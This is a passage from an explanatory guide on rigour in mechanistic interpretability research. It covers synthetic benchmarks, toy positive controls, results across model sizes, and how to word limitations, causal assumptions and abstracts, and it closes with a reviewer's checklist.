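Some correlation is expected, because accuracy tends to fall in any network as more of its components are overwritten. InterpBench's advantage over the compiled networks is more informative. It is good evidence that InterpBench is the more realistic of the two for testing ACDC. The evidence is weaker for other methods, especially those that use gradients, because the gradients in InterpBench networks are unusually small.

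The comparison also can't show that ACDC is equally accurate on the ordinary networks, because nobody knows their true circuits. Those networks were small and had learned the same algorithmic tasks, so the comparison helps justify extending results from compiled networks to trained ones, but not from small networks to large ones.

In a further test, the researchers overwrote components with zeros instead of averages, and some components outside the planted circuit affected the output. They accept that the planted circuits, which serve as the answer key, may therefore not be entirely correct, but point out that many researchers consider zeros unreliable for this purpose.

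InterpBench also ranks methods differently from earlier comparisons, which used a small number of tasks and included circuits that people had found by hand. In those comparisons, ACDC performed about as well as subnetwork probing, a gradient-based method. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). The larger number of test cases may have revealed a real difference, or the small gradients may have put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage.

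A more general objection to relying on such benchmarks is that a higher score may not mean a better method. Researchers who train a network realistically can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they had in mind, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they can't be sure that it resembles a naturally trained network.

Developers trying to make a model more capable can rely heavily on trial and error, because a higher score on a programming test is fairly close to what they want. Finding circuits in InterpBench's networks is only a means to finding them in other models. A team that keeps adjusting its method to raise its InterpBench score could end up with one that works only on networks trained the way InterpBench's were. Better benchmarks could make this less likely, but teams would still need to compare their methods with baselines, consider rival explanations and run fresh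 tests.

### A toy network as a positive control

Small networks can support a study of large ones in a more limited way, by showing that a technique can detect something when it is there. Quirke (2026) used a small network this way in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a study of attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

Researchers often say that an attention head has a certain role, such as selecting the operation in an arithmetic problem, after three tests show that removing the head damages performance, a probe can read the operation from its activation, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. Quirke added a fourth test, which moves the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the head selects the operation, the model should then add.

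One head in the Qwen model belonged to a set of five whose removal damaged time arithmetic far more than other tasks, and restoring its activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt made the answer to the addition about 3.4 times as probable. But an activation from another subtraction prompt made that same answer about 3.8 times as probable, so the head was affecting the answers in some broad way and not transferring addition.

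No head that Quirke tested passed all four tests. The study covered five kinds of task, but Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. Each kind of task had only 25 prompts, and most results for individual heads have no confidence intervals.

A failed transfer could also mean that the technique doesn't work. Quirke therefore trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract digits, using three seeds. All three networks learned both operations perfectly. In one, the choice of operation was stored compactly at a single position, and changing it there made the network carry out the other operation 94% of the time, up from 4%. The most effective random change of the same size did so 33% of the time. The other two networks had no such compact state, so the technique couldn't be tested on them.

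In another check, on Qwen itself, adding a direction for a known task to an ambiguous prompt raised the success rate on that task from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.

Quirke does not treat the toy result as proof that the technique would have worked on the large models. The toy network kept the operation in its *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, while the large models seem to rely on attention to override one operation with another. The transfers may therefore have failed because the heads do not carry a reusable operation, or because the technique cannot override an explicit instruction.

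The first three tests are still not enough under either explanation. A researcher who has found a head's apparent role in a small model should check that the role holds on other prompts in that model before claiming that it holds in larger models.

### Findings across model sizes

Some results in earlier sections come from language models of several sizes, so they indicate more directly what changes with scale.

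Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features, both in a small model and in a much larger one. The features overlapped less in the larger model, but those SAEs were also larger, so model size may not be the reason.

The comparison by Heap and colleagues shows why testing only a small model can mislead. Interpretability scores distinguished trained networks from random ones in the smallest model but not in the largest. A team that tested only the smallest could have concluded that the score reliably shows whether a network has learned anything.

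A finding can also transfer only in part. In Trott's study of attention heads, the heads appeared at a similar stage of training across model sizes, but their positions differed.

The largest models in these three comparisons have 7 to 8 billion weights, and the most capable current systems are probably much larger. Testing three or four sizes can reveal a trend, but researchers must still assume that it continues beyond the largest size tested. If a result weakens steadily as models grow, as in the comparison with random networks, a team has a specific reason to doubt that it holds in a larger model.

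### Making a prediction about the larger model

Researchers can test whether a small study is a good guide to a larger model by using it to predict a result in that model before measuring it. The prediction should be one that people wouldn't have made without the small study. Predicting that an SAE will do worse than a supervised probe is a weak test, because researchers would expect that even without a synthetic benchmark.

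The Matching Pursuit result suggests a better prediction. If Matching Pursuit reconstructs well by using accidental overlaps between directions, its lead over BatchTopK should shrink in wider models, where directions overlap less. A team could train both kinds of SAE on several models from one family, with the same number of active latents, and compare the leads. If the lead doesn't shrink, either overlap isn't the main cause of the lead in language models or something else changes with width and hides the effect.

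The invented team could do something similar with its uncertainty direction. Suppose it plants uncertainty and sentence length in synthetic activations and finds that its method returns a mixture when the two occur together, but the correct direction when they don't. In the team's original sentences, the unsure speakers said more. The team could then predict that steering its language model along the direction from those sentences will make the model write longer sentences, while steering along a direction from pairs of equal length will not.

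Before running the test, the team should decide how large a difference counts, for example 10% more words per sentence, and include random directions for comparison. If both predictions come true, the confusion found in the synthetic data also occurs in this model. That would be a good reason to use the same generator to look for other confusions of this kind, but finding 80% of the planted features would still not be a reason to expect the method to find 80% of the model's features.

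## Writing down the limits

By the end of a study, a team usually knows where its result is weak, but readers will know only if the paper describes each weakness precisely enough for them to allow for it or test it.

### What a useful limit contains

A stated limit is more useful when it says what there is too little of and how the result might change with more. Instead of "Our dataset is small," the hypothetical team that steers a model along an "uncertainty" direction could write this about its first study: "Our 100 items come from only 10 templates, and the number of successes per template ranged from 1 to 10 out of 10. The true success rate could be from about 35% to 87%. Adding templates would narrow this range much more than adding items from the same templates."

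A useful limit has four parts:

1. the assumption on which the result depends
2. why the assumption may be false
3. which way the result would move if it were false
4. what would test it

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cover the first two parts in the limitations section of SynthSAEBench, where they write that the correlations between their synthetic features are simplified and that nobody knows how strong they should be. They could have drawn the third from their own experiments. When they made the correlations stronger, SAEs explained more of the variance but became slightly worse at detecting features. They could therefore have written, "If features in language models are more correlated than ours, our scores probably understate how well SAEs reconstruct activations and slightly overstate how well they detect features." For the fourth part, they could have suggested measuring how often labelled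 concepts occur together in real text and setting the generator to match.

Stating the direction of an error also lets readers check the reasoning, which they can't do if they are told only that an estimate is imprecise. In the audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin measured how much each score jumped between successive snapshots of an SAE in training. In the limitations section, Chanin calls this a lower bound on the score's noise, because the jumps also include some real change in the SAE. But the real change should normally make the jumps larger than the noise alone, which would make them an upper bound.

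When the error could go either way, researchers should say so and give a range if they can. It also helps to say which conclusions a limit does not affect. To save computing time, Chanin tested the deliberately damaged SAEs on fewer datasets than usual. The paper warns that this changes the absolute scores, so the undamaged SAE gets 0.208 on SCR instead of 0.287, but says that comparisons between damaged and undamaged SAEs still hold because all of them were given the same reduced test.

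Some hedges are so broad that they leave no claim to test. For example, "The direction may relate to some aspects of uncertainty in certain contexts" is compatible with any result, and "Our findings may not generalise" is true of every study. Readers probably learn nothing about a study from a sentence that could appear unchanged in someone else's paper.

### How researchers write limitations

Two large conferences on language processing, EMNLP and ACL, made a limitations section compulsory in 2022 and 2023 respectively. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, checked the 15,944 papers accepted between then and 2025. Only 95 lacked the section, and 50 of those discussed their limits elsewhere. This compliance doesn't show that the sections are useful. In a trial run on 50 limitations sections, the researchers found so much material that wasn't about limitations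 that they created separate categories for it, including plans for future work and praise for the method.

*REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) describes three styles of limitations section identified in earlier research. In a *confession*, the authors ask reviewers to forgive a flaw: "Unfortunately, we had time to write only 10 templates." In a *dismissal*, they play it down: "Although we used 10 templates, the effect is clear." In a *reflection*, they explain what the flaw means for the findings. Reflection is the most useful, but the other two are common.

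One reason is that authors fear rejection. Smith, Amershi and colleagues worked with 30 researchers in machine learning and neighbouring fields, and saw signs that they associated admitting limits with stigma. Most had volunteered through social media for a study about limitations, so they probably mind discussing limits less than their colleagues do. The stigma may therefore be stronger than it appeared in the study.

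Another reason is a lack of guidance. The study produced exercises that authors can work through after finishing a project. They draw on a four-step procedure from medical research, in which researchers say where a limitation arose, explain its possible effect, say what else they could have done and why they didn't, and describe anything they did to reduce the problem. The third step is a good addition to the four parts above, because readers learn whether a better design was impractical or merely overlooked. But all four steps concern the completed study, and somebody who wants to build on it also needs to know what to test next.

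### Claims that go beyond the evidence

A good limitations section can't fix a claim that is too strong. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a system for measuring exaggeration in machine-learning papers, is based on the premise that such claims are rarely false outright but often go further than the evidence.

The most direct attempt to measure this in interpretability is the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, which found that about half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted the claims and rated both the method and the wording of each as observational, interventional or counterfactual. "Correlates with" is observational wording, "mediates" is interventional, and "encodes" and "the circuit" are counterfactual.

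The wording was rated higher than the method for 99 of the 185 claims with both ratings (53.5%, 95% interval about 44% to 63%). In most of these, the wording was one level too high, typically because researchers had intervened on some components and then called them "the circuit". In another 23, it was two levels too high, such as when a probe result was reported as showing what a model "encodes".

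The exact percentage is unreliable for several reasons:

- *It depends on the rater.* When the researchers ran the same model again with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%. Across all the models they tried, it ranged from 34% to 66%.
- *The raters often disagreed about wording.* Agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.6 beforehand.
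- *Hedges didn't count.* "May encode" got the same rating as "encodes". This probably had little effect, since the notes mention an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims.
- *The treatment of "encodes" is inconsistent.* The rating instructions put it in the top category, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. By the checklist, a probe would be enough to support it.

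The last problem affects every rater because they all followed the same instructions. The study is therefore good evidence that readers could take many claims too strongly, but weak evidence about how many authors intended the stronger reading.

The wording was too strong for 53.3% of the claims in abstracts and 52.9% of those elsewhere, which suggests that lack of space isn't the cause. Joshi and colleagues single out two papers for careful wording. Both mostly describe how a method performed, as in "probes fail to generalise", rather than what the model does internally.

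### Validation and identification

Even a carefully worded causal claim depends on assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, distinguish between *validation*, which measures what changed when researchers intervened, and *identification*, the reason for thinking this change singles out one mechanism. Researchers often report a validation score as if it also established identification. The table gives four common cases.

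| Method | Validation score | Assumption it doesn't test | How a result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the output after a swap | The effect passes only through the swapped component | The swap may activate another route that is normally idle |
| Steering with an SAE latent | Change in behaviour | The SAE's directions are the model's own basic units | A direction can affect behaviour without being such a unit |
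| Matching an algorithm to parts of a network | Share of swaps that the algorithm predicts | The search found a real match | A flexible search can produce a match that isn't there |
| Probing, then deleting what the probe found | Loss of performance | The concept is stored in one place, and the deletion removes all of it | Performance may survive because the concept is spread out |

These assumptions can be false. Lin and Liu cite an experiment that compared a small SAE with a larger one trained on the same data. About a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one, which is hard to explain if both had found the model's basic units.

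Lin and Liu ran two audits to see whether papers state such assumptions. In the first, one person examined ten well-known interpretability papers, including their main text. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five used a validation score in place of the assumptions, and another three partly did so. The two that kept the score separate from the assumptions were mainly critiques of existing methods.

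In the second audit, two people independently rated 30 papers. No paper was recorded as having a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 used a validation score as a substitute, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. By the stricter count, all six papers on SAEs did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier warnings about patching had made its users more careful.

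Both audits have serious weaknesses, most of which Lin and Liu acknowledge. They chose the papers deliberately, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. Even if the first ten had been a random sample, finding no such section in them would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having one.

The raters in the second audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the count of zero out of 30 adds almost nothing to the zero out of ten. The count of substitutions is probably too high, since some papers may separate validation from identification in the main text.

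Agreement between the two raters was also low. Their kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on substitution. Lin and Liu argue that the first figure supports their case, because clear statements of assumptions would be easy to recognise. But unclear rating rules would also produce disagreement, as would judging a whole paper by its abstract.

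Readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions, so papers should state them regardless of how many already do.

### A disclosure protocol and the objections to it

Lin and Liu propose five requirements, modelled on a convention in economics. The hypothetical team could meet them as follows:

1. *Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.* "Steering along this direction changes the model's answers" is causal. "This direction resembles our proxy" is not.
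2. *Name the strategy that supports it.* The team compares steering along its direction with steering along random directions of the same length.
3. *List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.* The team assumes, for example, that steering changes how the model judges the speaker and doesn't just disturb it in general.
4. *Test each central assumption, show how the conclusion depends on it, or say what would count against it.* A change in the answers about when the shop shuts would count against this one.
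5. *Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.* The team could then say that the direction affects the model's answers, but not that it does so through uncertainty.

One of the three objections Lin and Liu answer is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that the protocol applies only to papers that use causal language, so others can describe their results without such language. This doesn't quite meet the objection, because an engineer who says that an intervention reduces harmful answers makes a causal claim. But that claim needs fewer assumptions than one about the model's mechanism, and a fair comparison on suitable prompts may be enough to support it.

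A second objection is that formal disclosure is premature in such a young field. Lin and Liu reply that they aren't asking anyone to adopt a particular theory of causation, only to state what their experiments already assume. This is a good answer for most papers. In exploratory work, researchers may not yet know what they are assuming, but they can disclose that as well.

The third objection, that authors will fill the new section with boilerplate, is the hardest to dismiss. Lin and Liu want reviewers to separate real assumptions and tests from token ones, and they supply templates for each method. The templates make it easier to write a useful section, but authors can also copy them without adding anything of substance. The record of EMNLP and ACL shows that almost all authors will include a section if a rule requires it, but whether they write a good one depends on reviewers asking what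 would prove each assumption wrong.

### An abstract before and after

Here is how the hypothetical team might have written up its first study:

> Trustworthy AI systems must recognise when people are unsure. We introduce a method that discovers how large language models represent uncertainty. The direction it finds matches the model's true uncertainty direction with 90% accuracy. Steering along this direction controls the model's judgements about doubt and raises accuracy from 50% to 61%. We show that language models encode uncertainty linearly, opening the way to reliable monitoring of AI systems.

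The numbers come from the study, but almost every claim overstates the results. The "true" direction is a difference of means, and 0.9 is a cosine, not an accuracy. The 61% is the best result from 50 settings, measured on the same items the team used to choose the setting. The team tested one model, did not compare a linear account with any other, and did not study monitoring.

After the fresh run on new templates, the team could write:

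> We tested whether a direction found by our method changes how one language model answers yes/no questions about a speaker's uncertainty. The direction has a cosine of 0.9 with a difference-of-means direction. That direction is an imperfect proxy for uncertainty, because the unsure speakers in the sentences used to compute it also say more. In an exploratory sweep of 50 combinations of layer and steering strength, the best produced the predicted answer on 61 of 100 items from 10 templates, which could be luck. We then fixed that combination and tested it once on 194 new templates, with one item each. It produced the predicted answer on 104 (54%; 95% interval 47% to 60%). A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%. We did not find clear evidence that steering works at this setting, and a success rate much above 60% is unlikely.

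This version is twice as long and much less exciting. But a reader who sees nothing else will come away with roughly the right belief. The limitations section can then deal with the rest:

> We assume that the proxy's two sets of sentences differ only in how sure the speaker is, but they also differ in length. This could make our direction look closer to the model's own direction than it is, or further away. If the proxy's cosine with the model's own direction is 0.8, our direction's could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. Pairs of equal length would narrow this range. We also assume that our sweep found a good setting. It used only 10 templates, so it may have picked a poor setting, and our final test would then understate what steering can do. A larger sweep and another fresh test would show whether it did. Our items state the speaker's confidence in words, so we do not know whether steering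 would work better or worse when a speaker merely hesitates. Testing items with hesitant speech would show this. We tested one model and make no claim about others.

### Negative and exploratory results

The team could report its final test this way: "At this layer and strength, steering produced the predicted answer 54% of the time. Our sample gave us about an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%. We can't rule out a smaller effect here, or a larger one at another setting." "Steering had no significant effect" would be too weak, because readers can't tell from it whether the study ruled out a large effect or could hardly have detected anything. "Language models have no uncertainty direction" would be far too strong a conclusion from this test.

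The team should also report a positive control. For example, it could steer the same model along a direction known to change the language of its answers, and show that the language changed.

Chanin's audit, which advises against using SCR and TPP, is a good example of how to word negative findings. It reports the settings at which the two measures failed. It doesn't treat the measures that passed as proven, because they could still have faults that nobody can detect without knowing a language model's true features.

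An exploratory result needs different wording, which tells readers how the researchers found it. If the team noticed that the steered model seemed to say "maybe" more often, it could write: "While reading the steered answers, we noticed more uses of 'maybe' (31, compared with 18 without steering). We had not planned this comparison, and we also looked at about a dozen other words. We offer it as a hypothesis, which others could test by counting 'maybe' in answers to new items." The number of other words is the most important detail, because one word in a dozen can easily stand out by chance.

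### Which limits belong in the abstract

A limit belongs in the abstract if someone who reads only the abstract would otherwise draw the wrong conclusion. The hypothetical team should therefore say in its abstract that it used a single model and a proxy, how many templates it used, and how it chose the setting. The possible effect of hesitant speech can appear later in the paper, because the abstract makes no claim about it.

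Some medical journals already require abstracts to state a study's limits, according to Smith, Amershi and colleagues, because misread findings can seriously harm people. Machine-learning papers often put their limits at the back. The introduction to SynthSAEBench states that performance on the benchmark transfers to SAEs on real language models, but the warning that nobody knows the right settings for the data is in an appendix, which many readers won't see.

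A few words are often enough to state the scope of a claim. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) recommends replacing "state-of-the-art" with phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" when a lead is narrow or inconsistent. It warns that readers may come to take the new phrase to mean the same as the old one, so authors should also report how often their method wins and by how much. Interpretability researchers can similarly write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit", or "one language model" instead of "large language models", without making the sentence longer.

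### A reviewer's checklist

1. *What exactly is the claim?* Try to restate it in one sentence that names the model or generator, the comparison and the kind of data. If the abstract doesn't allow this, ask the authors to do it.
2. *Do the verbs match the evidence?* Ask what evidence, beyond a probe or a single intervention, supports "uses", "encodes" or "the mechanism".
3. *If there is a planted answer, does the network use it?* Look for a test in which the planted cue and its rivals conflict.
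4. *If there is a proxy, who has checked it?* Look for tests on a perfect solution and on a damaged one.
5. *What does the same analysis find where there is nothing to find?* Look for random networks or random directions, and for a simple method with equal tuning.
6. *What does the claim generalise over, and how many of those did the authors test?* Depending on the claim, count templates, training runs or models, not just prompts.
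7. *How many settings did the authors try?* The main result should come from data that played no part in choosing one.
8. *Which rival explanation would predict a different result?* If the authors didn't run that test, the claim should leave room for the rival.
9. *What does a causal claim assume?* Ask which result would have led the authors to give up each assumption.
10. *If the result is negative, could the study have found an effect?* Look for the smallest effect it could reliably detect and for a case in which the procedure worked.
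11. *Can a reader act on each limit?* It should say which way the result might move, or that nobody knows, and what would test it.
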